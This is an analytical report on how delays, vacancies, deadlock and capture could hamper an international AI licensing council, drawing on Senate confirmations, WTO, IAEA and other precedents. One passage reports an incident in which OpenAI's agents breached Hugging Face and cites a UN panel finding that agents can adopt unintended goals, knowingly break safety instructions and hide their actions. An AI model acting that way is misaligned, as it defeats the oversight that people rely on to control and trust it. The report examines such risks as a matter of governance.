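Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump's Diplomatic Nominees* (2026) quotes Semafor's explanation that a single Republican senator can object to any name on the list. The formal procedure requires only a majority, so this seems to be a courtesy Republicans extend to each other. In 2025, they took away much of the Democrats' power to delay nominees but kept some of it for themselves.

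Lake and Mastriano had already got past one objector. *Cornyn drops Kari Lake opposition after PEPFAR ‘assurances’* (Sivak, 2026) reports that John Cornyn, another Republican, let their nominations out of committee in July after receiving assurances about PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS abroad. The administration's deal with him did not prevent another senator from stopping them in December.

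From January, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which nominations come to a vote. Group votes will help Trump little unless the new majority wants to hold them. A president who had to fill a seat on an AI council in those circumstances could choose someone acceptable to the other party, offer a concession or leave the seat empty. The other member states would have no say, even if their council needed the American member to reach a quorum.

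### Six reasons for delay

Party conflict causes some of the delay. A party that cannot defeat a president's nominees can still use up the Senate's time by demanding a recorded vote on each one. In the months before the 2025 change, the Senate took nearly ten times as many recorded votes on Trump's executive nominees as it had on Barack Obama's in the same period. Few of those votes can have depended on the nominee's merits.

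Disputes within a party can be just as hard to resolve. Two nominees for the Pentagon's policy office, Austin Dahmer and Alex Velez-Green, had waited more than a year by November 2026, according to Raw Story's *Republicans revolt against Hegseth as Pentagon picks fall victim* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. They were caught in a feud between the Pentagon's policy chief and congressional Republicans, which had worsened when the Pentagon withdrew an army brigade from Romania. Officials did not expect Democrats to support the pair either.

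Senators also use nominees to bargain over other matters. One ambassador told AlZubaidy and colleagues that the Foreign Relations Committee did not move the nomination for more than six months while it tried to get unrelated information from the State Department's Africa Bureau. Michael Desmond, a nominee for chief counsel of the tax service, waited because a senator wanted to draw attention to a dispute over tax deductions. Another senator supported Chris Koos, a nominee for the board of the railway company Amtrak, but placed a hold on him because the senator wanted more board members from outside the north-east. Desmond and Koos each waited a year or more and then received more than 80 votes.

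Holding up a nomination works best when the administration badly wants the post filled. A seat on a licensing council would be a tempting target just before an important vote, because a senator could ask for a lot in return for releasing the nominee.

Some senators block nominees because they object to the body itself. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would not confirm anyone to lead the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress changed its structure, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A senator who agrees with Kratsios that foreign governments should have no say over American AI could likewise oppose every nominee to the council. A better-qualified nominee would not help, and might increase the senator's opposition by making the council more effective.

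Conflicts of interest are a more legitimate reason for delay, and they would be common on an AI council because many experts have ties to AI companies. Nominees would have to disclose these ties and perhaps sell their shares, which is difficult if the company is not listed on a stock exchange. They might also have to stay out of decisions about a former employer, and if there are only a handful of frontier companies, they could miss many of the council's most important votes.

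A crowded Senate calendar also delays appointments. More than a third of the Biden nominations in the Partnership's 2024 report went to the Foreign Relations Committee. When nominations reach the full Senate, leaders tend to put judges first, since judges can serve for decades and executive appointees stay for about two years on average. Nominees to boards and commissions often wait the longest. In December 2026, senators also had to keep the government funded beyond 11 December. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at Brookings, told Trapnell she suspected the Senate would stop work once it had dealt with the remaining nominees.

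Finally, the government may fail to nominate anyone. It may have other priorities, struggle to find a willing candidate, or dislike the council and prefer not to admit it. Leaving a seat empty attracts less attention than withdrawing from a treaty, and where parliament must confirm appointments, ministers can let people assume that parliament is to blame. Other member states could check whether the government had nominated someone, but not how hard it was pushing for confirmation.

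These causes need different remedies. Voting on nominees in groups can overcome party obstruction and save time, and clearer financial rules can resolve conflicts of interest. A deadline in the treaty might hurry a government that has neglected to choose anyone, but it would do little to persuade a senator who wants the council to fail.

### The case for confirmation

Senators confirm officials partly to check whether they are competent and whom they might favour. Rybicki adds that the process gives the Senate influence over policy, since senators can reject nominees or obtain promises from them before confirming them. Both purposes would matter on a licensing council. A single vote there could be worth billions of dollars to a company or let it start a dangerous project, so voters might reasonably want to know which companies have paid the person casting it.

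A hearing also makes nominees answer for a policy in public. At a hearing in November 2026, senators of both parties objected to a plan to replace the electromagnetic catapults on aircraft carriers with steam-powered ones. Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, told Hung Cao, the nominee to lead the navy, that a return to steam was "a nonstarter", Raw Story reports. Senators could similarly ask nominees to an AI council what would lead them to vote to stop a training run.

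Senate confirmation of the American member would also partly answer Kratsios's objection to a council. It would give elected representatives some control over that member's vote, though none over the votes of other countries.

Nominations that fail usually do so in committee, which gives some support to the idea that committees screen out unsuitable people. But the Partnership for Public Service notes that the reasons are often unknown. Incomplete paperwork and policy disputes also stop nominees, so the 57 nominations that failed in committee cannot all count as successful vetting.

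The defence is also a better argument for scrutiny than for delay. A committee has usually finished examining nominees by the time they reach the calendar, and the Senate seldom learns much more in another 70 days. The large majorities that eventually confirmed Desmond and Koos suggest that it learned little about them from a year's delay.

Delay may even produce worse officials. Alice Hill, a former nominee for a senior post at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, told AlZubaidy and colleagues that the vetting was "so thorough as to be a deterrent." Nominees put their careers on hold because a new job or a large financial change can mean redoing the forms. Wealthy people can afford to wait, and well-connected people can ask friends in the Senate for help. An AI researcher with neither advantage might take another job instead, and one who did wait a year would start with less current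 technical knowledge.

Brookings recommends reducing the number of posts that need Senate confirmation, now about 1,340. That would give senators more time for the most important ones. Nominees for a council seat with a vote on frontier research should probably still have a confirmation hearing.

### Hearings in Europe and appointments by cabinet

The European Commission has one member from each EU state, so it resembles a council with equal seats, although its members must act independently of their governments. Each government proposes a candidate, and the Commission's president-elect assigns each a policy area. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee examines the candidates' financial interests, then other committees question them in public, usually for about three hours. Parliament votes on the Commission as a whole, so it cannot formally reject a single candidate, but the threat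 of rejecting them all usually persuades a government to replace a candidate the committees oppose.

In 2019 the European Parliament's rejection of three candidates delayed the new European Commission by a month, from 1 November to 1 December. The legal affairs committee objected to the Romanian and Hungarian candidates over conflicts of interest, and two policy committees rejected the French candidate, Sylvie Goulard, after questions about her conduct and outside work. All three countries had to find someone else, and Romania's new nomination was delayed when its government lost a confidence vote in October. Britain, which was preparing to leave the EU, named nobody, so the Commission took office without a British member.

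The hearings found problems that national governments had missed or ignored. Parliament approved the whole Commission a little over four months after electing Ursula von der Leyen to lead it, less than the average wait for one of Biden's nominees. The common starting date probably helped, because any government that was late delayed all the others and came under pressure from them. The old Commission stayed in office in the meantime, so there was no gap, but a new AI council would have no predecessor to fill in.

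Many countries fill diplomatic posts without a parliamentary vote. In Britain and Germany, the government chooses ambassadors and could probably fill a council seat within weeks. The danger is that nobody outside the government examines the choice. Peter Mandelson became Britain's ambassador to the United States in February 2025, and the government dismissed him that September after new details emerged of his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A public hearing might have revealed some of this before he was appointed, though it could also have missed it.

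Appointment by the cabinet alone does not guarantee speed either, as Australia's vacancy on the Safety Report's advisory panel showed.

### Waiting for nine seats

When several legislatures have to confirm members, the slowest can take far longer than the average. Suppose a council has nine seats and all nine countries nominate someone on the same day. Suppose also that the waits are independent and that each follows an *exponential distribution* with an average of 193 days, so a nominee's chance of confirmation on any given day stays at about one in 193, however long they have already waited.

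With nine people waiting, the first confirmation comes after an average of 193/9, or about 21 days. Eight people are then left, so the next takes another 193/8, or 24 days. The average time to fill six seats is

193 × (1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4) ≈ 192 days.

The remaining gaps get longer as fewer people are left, averaging 64 days, then 97, and finally 193 for the last person.

| Seats filled | Average time |
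|---|---|
| 1 | 21 days |
| 3 | 73 days |
| 5 | 144 days |
| 6 | 192 days |
| 8 | 353 days |
| 9 | 546 days |

A council with a quorum of six could therefore start after about six months, while one that needed all nine members could start only after about a year and a half. After 193 days, the chance that all nine are in office is less than 2 percent. After a year, there is still a 77 percent chance that at least one seat is empty.

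The exponential distribution overstates how many nominees are confirmed quickly. It implies that 37 percent are confirmed within 90 days, but only about 25 percent of Biden's were confirmed within three months. In a more realistic version, every nominee waits at least 60 days, plus an exponentially distributed time that averages 133 days. The overall average is still 193 days, and filling six seats still takes about 192 days, but the time to fill all nine falls to about 436 days.

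The example applies the American average to all nine countries, which is too pessimistic for most of them. If six governments could appoint members immediately and only three needed American-style confirmation, the council would have six members on the first day. Under the original model, it would still wait an average of 354 days for the other three.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. The waits may not be independent, since an argument about whether the council should exist could delay nominees in several countries at once. The model also assumes that every nominee eventually succeeds, but in the Partnership's 2024 data, only about 89 percent of Biden's nominations succeeded. If that rate applied in all nine countries, there would be only about a 36 percent chance of every first nominee succeeding, so at least one government would probably have to nominate someone else.

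## What empty seats and disputes do to the council's work

An empty seat does little harm while the council still has a quorum. Without one, the council cannot make any decision that requires a vote, even if all the remaining members agree. Disputes can also stop a full council from making decisions. In either case, staff carry on under whatever authority they still have, and governments that need an answer sooner look for it elsewhere.

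### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. It has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. The WTO's member governments fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States, unhappy with the body's rulings, blocked a reappointment in 2016 and every new appointment from 2017. When the terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, the body could no longer take on new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

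All seven seats on the WTO's Appellate Body are still empty. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start to fill them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that are not in the WTO agreements, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejects letting the body operate fully while members discuss reform. Those discussions go back to 2022, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), so waiting for reform before filling the seats could take a very long time.

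The vacancies do so much damage because they let a government block a ruling by appealing it. A panel of trade experts rules on each dispute first, and members adopt its report within 60 days unless one side appeals or everyone agrees to reject it. An appealed report is not binding until the appeal is over, and with nobody to hear the appeal, it never ends. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same in January 2023 after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

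The WTO has a different rule for setting up a panel. At the November meeting, the United States also objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties, but it can block that request only once. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to drop it. The United States can therefore delay a panel for a few weeks, but it can hold up an appointment for years.

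### What happens when a council decides nothing

How much a stopped council matters depends on the default outcome in its treaty.

If research can proceed until a licensing council rules on it, delay favours developers, and a government that wants its own laboratory to go ahead would have a reason to leave its seat empty. The WTO's appeal rule gives a similar advantage to a government that has lost before a panel, because it can keep its tariff while the appeal is pending.

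Suppose a council of 15 decides by simple majority and has a quorum of ten, and nine members want to forbid a run while six want to allow it. If everyone attends, the nine win. If the six stay away, the council lacks a quorum and cannot vote, so the run goes ahead. The six can also claim they missed the meeting for ordinary reasons.

If research cannot proceed until the council approves it, delay favours opponents, who no longer have to show that a project is dangerous. In the same council, six members who expected to lose a vote on allowing a run could stop it by staying away. A government could use this tactic to hold back a rival country's laboratory. Doing so would also hold back its own companies, which might deter China or the United States but not a country with no frontier developer.

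A ban by default also tempts companies to evade it, more so the longer they wait for a decision. A company might move its run to a country outside the treaty, split it into pieces that each fall below the limit, or find ways to get more out of a model it already has. The mining company that turned to American law while the International Seabed Authority's rules were unfinished is an example of this risk.

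When a restriction is temporary, a deadlocked council can end it by failing to renew it. In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads, and they renewed that promise for more than two decades. It has now lapsed, so it no longer stops governments from charging the duties. The WTO's General Council decided nothing about it, or about anything else of substance, at a two-day meeting in October 2026, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. Similarly, if an AI treaty paused large training runs for a year at a time, the pause would end whenever the council failed to agree on renewal.

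Forbidding the largest runs by default seems safer, since a council can allow a delayed project later but may be unable to undo an accident. That argument depends on the members controlling enough of the world's chips to enforce the ban. If they don't, a long wait for a decision could push the riskiest work to places where nobody inspects it. The argument also leaves out how delay would harm patients and others who would have benefited from the research, which is a serious omission if a dispute unrelated to safety idles the council for a year.

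### Decisions that wait

The IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, shows that members can all be present and still fail to agree on instructions for the staff. Its General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, normally updates five resolutions each year, on nuclear safety, nuclear security, safeguards, technical cooperation and the uses of nuclear technology. Members agreed on none of them at the session of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to an announcement by the Russian mission in Vienna reported in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The mission said these resolutions set the priorities for the agency's secretariat.

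Russia was a party to the arguments, so its account needs support from elsewhere. Life.ru's *Постпред Ульянов* (2026) reports that the European Union's closing statement also acknowledged a failure to update the technical resolutions, for the second year running. But Life.ru is a state-funded Russian outlet, and its summary of the EU's position is second-hand. The failure probably did happen, since Russia and the EU would have little reason to agree on it otherwise, but it is much less clear who caused it.

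Though partly paralysed, the conference adopted a resolution calling for IAEA safeguards at all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, according to an Egyptian government announcement reported in Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). The rules do not require consensus. If a committee of all members cannot agree on a text, the draft can go to the full conference for a decision, as IAEA (2025) explains. In 2025 the conference adopted a resolution on nuclear safety in Ukraine by 62 votes to 7, with 46 abstentions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian MFA welcomes adoption of IAEA resolution on nuclear safety* (2025).

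Members could therefore have voted on the five resolutions too. They presumably held back because a technical programme works better with everyone's cooperation, and because a vote this year makes it harder to insist on consensus next year. Seeking consensus gives a lot of influence to whoever objects to a detail. In 2024 the committee's negotiators seemed close to consensus on all of a long nuclear safety text except paragraph 117 (IAEA, 2024).

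Delegates also seem to have given up sooner in 2026. The Russian mission noted that the session was about 20 hours shorter than the one in 2025, when delegations left towards dawn on Saturday.

The agency's smaller Board of Governors did act that month. It voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to have the director-general report its resolutions on Iran to the Security Council, diplomats told Al-Monitor (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran complained that the board had acted without consensus, but the resolution stood. Inspections still depended on the agency's separate agreements with each country. The conference's failure therefore did little immediate harm, leaving the staff with old instructions instead of new ones. An agency with nearly 70 years of established practice can tolerate that, but a new AI council might have no old instructions to fall back on.

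Governments on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, delay texts in another way, by approving the summary of each report line by line and by consensus, with the scientists who wrote it in the room. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the grouping would affect their obligations in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the underlying chapters, which governments do not edit. In Interlaken in 2023, approval of the final report in its assessment cycle ran two days over schedule, and some delegates from poorer countries had to leave before the end.

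A two-day delay hardly matters for a report that takes years, but disputes over the timetable cause longer ones. At meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments repeatedly failed to agree on when the next set of reports should appear. Many wanted them ready for a review of the Paris climate agreement in 2028, while others said this left too little time for research and review in developing countries. The scientists could start work, but they didn't know their deadline.

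The line-by-line process makes it harder for a government to dispute a sentence in later negotiations once it has accepted it, a benefit that critics tend to overlook. An AI council might well want the same commitment for a definition of a dangerous capability, which it could use for years, but it would not have time to repeat the process for each new model.

The International Joint Commission, which handles rivers and lakes shared by the United States and Canada, should be a good test of what empty seats delay. Each country has three seats. The US Senate must confirm the American commissioners, while the Canadian cabinet appoints Canada's. Under the treaty of 1909, a majority of commissioners can decide a matter, and if they split evenly, each country's commissioners report to their own government. If a majority means four of the six, Canada's commissioners could not decide anything while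 the American seats were empty.

It is hard to identify a decision that a vacancy alone held up. Expert boards do much of the commission's work and can continue without a full set of commissioners. On 1 December 2026, for example, one board published a draft report on a watershed shared by British Columbia, Montana and Idaho, according to the International Joint Commission's *International Elk-Kootenai/y Watershed Study Board Seeks Public Comment on Draft Report* (2026). The study came late, but most of the delay occurred before the commissioners had anything to decide. The Ktunaxa Nation, an Indigenous people whose territory includes the watershed, began asking in 2012 for an inquiry into pollution from coal mines. The two governments did not send the matter to the commission until March 2024, after long reluctance in Canada.

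### Caretakers and cautious staff

When an organisation's top post is empty, somebody has to decide who may act as its leader. After the WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, left at the end of August 2020, members could not agree on which of his four deputies should stand in, so the four shared the work for six months. In October most members were ready to appoint Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, but the Trump administration objected. She took office in March 2021, after the Biden administration had withdrawn the objection. The organisation kept running, but four deputies with no clear leader were poorly placed to press governments for difficult compromises.

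National regulators have more experience of working without a quorum. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines between states, has five seats and needs three members to act. A resignation in February 2017 left it with two. Just before that, the commissioners temporarily authorized staff to accept uncontested filings and to let new rates take effect provisionally, with refunds if the commission later decided otherwise. Staff could not approve major new pipelines, so several, including one that cost about $2 billion, had to wait until new commissioners restored the quorum in August.

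An AI secretariat with similar powers could extend a licence for a training run whose plan had not changed, or continue its inspections. But the council would still have to vote on the decisions that matter most, such as an application to train the largest model yet. Provisional approval would not help much either, because a regulator cannot easily recall a model whose weights have leaked, the way it can refund an excessive gas bill.

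When seats are empty, the remaining members may be tempted to keep making decisions. From the start of 2008, the US National Labor Relations Board had only two members in five seats, and over 27 months those two decided nearly 600 cases. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the law required at least three members, which put all those decisions in doubt. An AI company that disliked a ruling from a depleted council would make the same argument, and its home government might welcome a reason not to enforce the ruling.

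Staff also have reason to be more cautious when members are divided. Suppose the secretariat has to say whether a model can help design a biological weapon. If members agree on how to handle such findings, staff can publish and expect support. If half of them have a company to protect, any clear answer will anger governments that vote on the secretariat's budget and its director's job. Staff can avoid this by studying a narrower question or asking for another round of tests. The extra tests may also be scientifically justified, so it is hard to tell whether staff requested them to avoid a dispute.

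Direct evidence of such avoidance is scarce because there is no record of reports that were never written. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) describes the WTO Secretariat as under increasing pressure, including over the information it makes public. This is one observer's judgement, and pressure does not prove that staff have withheld anything. Still, the incentive is strong enough that it would be surprising if nobody responded to it.

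### Governments that go their own way

Governments that can't get a decision from an organisation often try to do without it. In 2020 the EU, China and a group of other WTO members agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators. The arbitrators decided their first case, about Colombian duties on frozen chips from Europe, in December 2022, within the 90 days allowed. At the November 2026 meeting, several members urged others to join. The arrangement is sensible, but it covers only the countries that choose to join, and the United States has not joined.

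The EU also took a less cooperative step in 2021, when it gave itself the power to impose trade sanctions on a country that loses before a panel and then appeals to the empty Appellate Body. This gives European exporters some recourse, but it also lets one side in a dispute decide how far to punish the other, which the WTO's system was meant to prevent.

In AI, like-minded governments could agree on licences among themselves while a world council was deadlocked. If they controlled the supply of chips, their agreement might work better than the council. A single government that lost patience could impose export controls, or drop its own limits because a rival had dropped its limits.

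The oldest and most discouraging precedent is the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in its first resolution in January 1946. Its members were those of the Security Council, plus Canada. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear work everywhere. A country facing punishment would have no veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it insisted on keeping the veto.

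On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the plan also needed Security Council approval and Soviet cooperation. In May 1948 the commission declared an impasse, and in June the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing its work. The commission suspended its meetings on 29 July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

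Faster appointments would not have prevented that failure. While diplomats talked, both governments remained free to build weapons. By the official count, the American stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to 170 in 1949. An AI council whose members disagreed about whether verification or a halt to research should come first could likewise spend three years talking while research continued.

Outvoting a powerful state does not solve this problem. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called the IAEA conference's draft resolution on Ukraine legally and politically void and said nobody would carry it out, according to Vedomosti's *МИД РФ назвал проект резолюции МАГАТЭ по Украине ничтожным* (2026). Russian forces occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so carrying out the resolution depends on Russia.

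Deadlock can drive governments away from cooperation, but it can also result from their turning away. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) argues that consensus becomes hard to sustain once powerful states believe that bilateral pressure serves them better. The analysis appeared in June, after a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, held from 28 April to 22 May, collapsed.

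The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without consensus, and its president called the result "disastrous for this regime," according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* records that the American delegate accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired in February, before the conference opened, and nothing had replaced it. Chatham House adds that even the draft agreement would have weakened earlier commitments. Adopting it would have given the conference a consensus but done little for disarmament.

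### Measuring the delay against AI progress

A late decision is worse in a field that changes quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons, measured mostly on software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

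The average Biden nominee waited 193 days for Senate confirmation. Since 3.6 months is about 110 days, that wait covers 193/110, or about 1.75, doublings. The growth is therefore

2^1.75 ≈ 3.4.

The same calculation works for other delays:

| Delay | Days | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed wait, lower end | 60 | 1.5 times |
| Amodei's proposed wait, upper end | 90 | 1.8 times |
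| From the UN resolution to the appointment of its AI panel | 170 | 2.9 times |
| Average confirmation under Biden | 193 | 3.4 times |
| All nine seats filled in the earlier example | 546 | 31 times |

According to METR, the best public models can manage tasks of up to 27 hours, on new problems with checkable answers. If the trend continued for another 193 days, the figure would be about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks. A council that planned its safety tests for today's models and then could not meet for those 193 days would probably have to redesign the tests before using them.

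These numbers show how fast the field moves during a vacancy. They do not measure danger, because a model that can do longer programming tasks is not necessarily harder to control, and it still fails half of the tasks at the limit of its time horizon. The trend may also slow or speed up. One vacancy does not stop a council that keeps its quorum. If the treaty forbids large runs by default and companies obey, the delay should prevent part of the growth in the table.

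In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, outlined an American law under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. People could use that time to test the new model and prepare for its effects. A vacancy of 193 days lasts more than twice as long as the upper end of that range, but it produces no extra test results, and under a permissive default it doesn't slow the company.

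Amodei's figures also suggest that a council that wanted to rule on each major model during the wait would have two or three months to receive the evidence, examine it and vote. A company could complete two such waits in a row before a nominee who took as long as the average Biden nominee joined the council.

### Why the UN's scientific panel was quicker

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the best evidence that an international body can keep up with AI, at least for some kinds of work. It published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, 120 days after its first meeting and in time for governments' AI dialogue in Geneva the following week. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities, and that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

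The panel responded even faster to the summer's security incident, the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It released a brief on 21 September, about two months after the breach. The summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), identifies three conditions that came together in a real system: a goal people had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. Poor basic cybersecurity explains part of the incident, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

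The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't find that uncertainty reassuring. It pointed to practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents. This was useful work, done reasonably quickly by volunteers in their first year.

Advisory work has advantages over licensing. No company loses a licence because of what a report says. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending a particular policy, which removes many of the hardest arguments. American opposition did not stop the panel from publishing, because it needed nothing from Washington. A licensing council would need substantial help from the US government to halt OpenAI's next training run.

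But making a council advisory does not guarantee that it will work quickly. IPCC reports are advisory, and governments still spend days arguing over single sentences in the summaries. The nuclear review conference failed to agree on a document that would not, by itself, have bound anyone to new obligations. Some bodies that do more than advise can act despite objections. The IAEA's board voted to send its resolutions on Iran to the Security Council despite open opposition, and the WTO can set up a dispute panel even if the country facing the complaint objects.

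The need for every government to accept a text seems to slow these bodies down most. The UN panel doesn't need governments or UN officials to approve its findings, which helps explain its pace better than its lack of legal force does. Legal force and the need for approval are connected, however, because governments are more likely to demand a veto over a decision they expect to bind them. Even if an AI council let its scientists publish without approval, its members might still fail to agree on what to do about the findings.

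Even the panel's main schedule is slow compared with the technology. Its next annual report is due for the second global dialogue in May 2027, ten months after the first report. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold in between. The briefs can fill some of that gap if members with full-time jobs elsewhere can keep writing them.

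## How states, companies or staff could capture the council

A council that fills its seats and reaches clear decisions can still serve the wrong interests. A powerful state might trade favours for other members' votes, and a large contributor might threaten to stop paying. Companies could gain influence by supplying experts and information that the council lacks. The secretariat could steer members by choosing what they discuss and read. Much of this is legal, and the people doing it may believe they are helping.

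### Trading favours for votes

A government that expects to lose a vote can win over members who care little about the question by offering them something they badly want, such as a loan, a trade concession or a supply of AI chips. When Lauren Lovelace explained American opposition to the UN's scientific panel in February, she refused to cede authority to "international bodies that may be influenced by authoritarian regimes," according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. However, much of the research on vote buying is about the United States.

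Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Kuziemko and Werker used this rotation to test whether a temporary seat brings a country more aid. They compared the aid each developing country received during its term with what it received at other times, allowing for regional trends and year-to-year changes in aid. Their data cover American aid from 1946 to 2001 and UN aid from 1960 onward.

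American aid rose by an average of 59 percent while a country had a seat on the UN Security Council, and UN aid rose by 8 percent. These averages are weak evidence, because the American figure is significant only at the 10 percent level and the UN figure could easily be due to chance. The differences between years are more persuasive. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra American aid in the years with the fewest articles, but in the years with the most, American aid rose by nearly 170 percent and UN aid by 53 percent. Countries start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they can't time their terms to match a crisis that makes their votes valuable.

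The timing also suggests vote buying. American aid rose in the year a country won election and fell back to about its old level after the term ended. If the seat had merely drawn attention to the country's needs, some of the extra aid would probably have lasted. Most of the increase in UN aid came from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence. States can also use aid to punish, as the United States did when it cut aid to Yemen for refusing to support the use of force against Iraq.

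Kuziemko and Werker's evidence has two weaknesses. The increase in the busiest years falls to about 110 percent, and becomes less certain, once they allow for each country's income. They also studied who had a seat, not how members voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses voting records from 1960 to 2015 and finds that American allies that voted with the United States received more direct aid. Less friendly countries that did so tended to get International Monetary Fund loans instead, a favour American voters were less likely to notice. Anyone checking an AI council for bought votes would therefore have to look well beyond direct aid.

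The average country in Kuziemko and Werker's sample received about $26 million a year in US aid, in 1996 dollars. An increase of 170 percent is about $45 million, so ten votes in a busy year would cost about $450 million, or a little under $1 billion at today's prices. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because aid also pays for things other than votes, but governments and companies spend far more than that on AI data centres.

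The International Whaling Commission is a closer parallel to a council with equal seats. Any country can join, whether or not it hunts whales, and each has one vote. In 1982 its members voted to suspend commercial whaling. Japan, which wanted to resume, gave fisheries aid to Caribbean, African and Pacific countries, and many of them voted with it. Dominica's environment minister, Atherton Martin, resigned in 2000 over his government's support for Japan, which he blamed on aid. A year later Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, told Australia's public broadcaster that Japan used aid and diplomacy to win support, and that he saw nothing wrong with this.

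The Japanese government denied buying votes. Its allies said they believed in the sustainable use of the sea, which is plausible for countries that live partly from fishing. Still, the economist Christian Dippel concluded in 2015 that aid influenced votes in the commission. Opponents of whaling had also used pressure. American law allowed the government to cut the fishing rights of countries that undermined whale conservation, and in 1984 Japan agreed to drop its formal objection to the ban, hoping to keep its access to American waters.

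Japan's side won a simple majority in the International Whaling Commission in 2006, when members voted 33 to 32 to declare that the ban on commercial whaling was no longer necessary. The declaration had no legal effect, because lifting the ban takes three quarters of the votes. Japan's last attempt to lift it lost by 41 to 27 in 2018. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed under the same rule at that meeting, with 39 votes in favour and 25 against, so Japan's allies could block a new policy even though they were far too few to change the existing one. Japan left the commission the following year.

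### Threatening to stop paying

A large contributor can pressure the whole council at once by paying late or hinting that it might not pay at all. The secretariat then has to freeze hiring or cancel inspections, and everyone knows which decision would restore the funding.

A large funder can try to remove an official it dislikes by threatening to withhold its dues. Before the vote that dismissed José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation in 2002, members had to consider what would happen if the United States withheld its dues, which were more than a fifth of the budget. The threat does not always work. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, although American law barred payments to any UN body that did so. The United States stopped paying its 22 percent of the budget, and UNESCO cut its programmes but kept Palestine as a member.

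Financial rules can make non-payment more damaging. Suppose members owed the UN $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent all $80. Its accounts would show $20 of the budget as unspent, and before a recent rule change it had to return that $20 to members even though it had never received it. Secretary-General António Guterres described this as a double blow in a briefing on 1 July 2026, according to a UN transcript. The day before, member states had agreed, on a trial basis, that the UN would return unspent funds only when it had the cash.

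The UN's scientific panel has no secure budget. The UN General Assembly invited governments, companies and foundations to support it with voluntary contributions, provided these were public. The panel's first report named four funders: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report did not give the amounts or conditions of the funding. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the panel could continue if one of the four withdrew.

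### What companies can supply

A licensing council would need help from frontier companies. Only the company that built a model has its training records, and it may be the only one with enough computing power to repeat an important test.

The prospect of a job at one of these companies can influence an examiner's decisions even if nobody mentions it. In 2018 the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann compared the decisions of American patent examiners with their later careers. Examiners granted more patents to the companies that eventually hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. An examiner of AI models would have far fewer possible employers than a patent examiner, and the salaries would be much higher.

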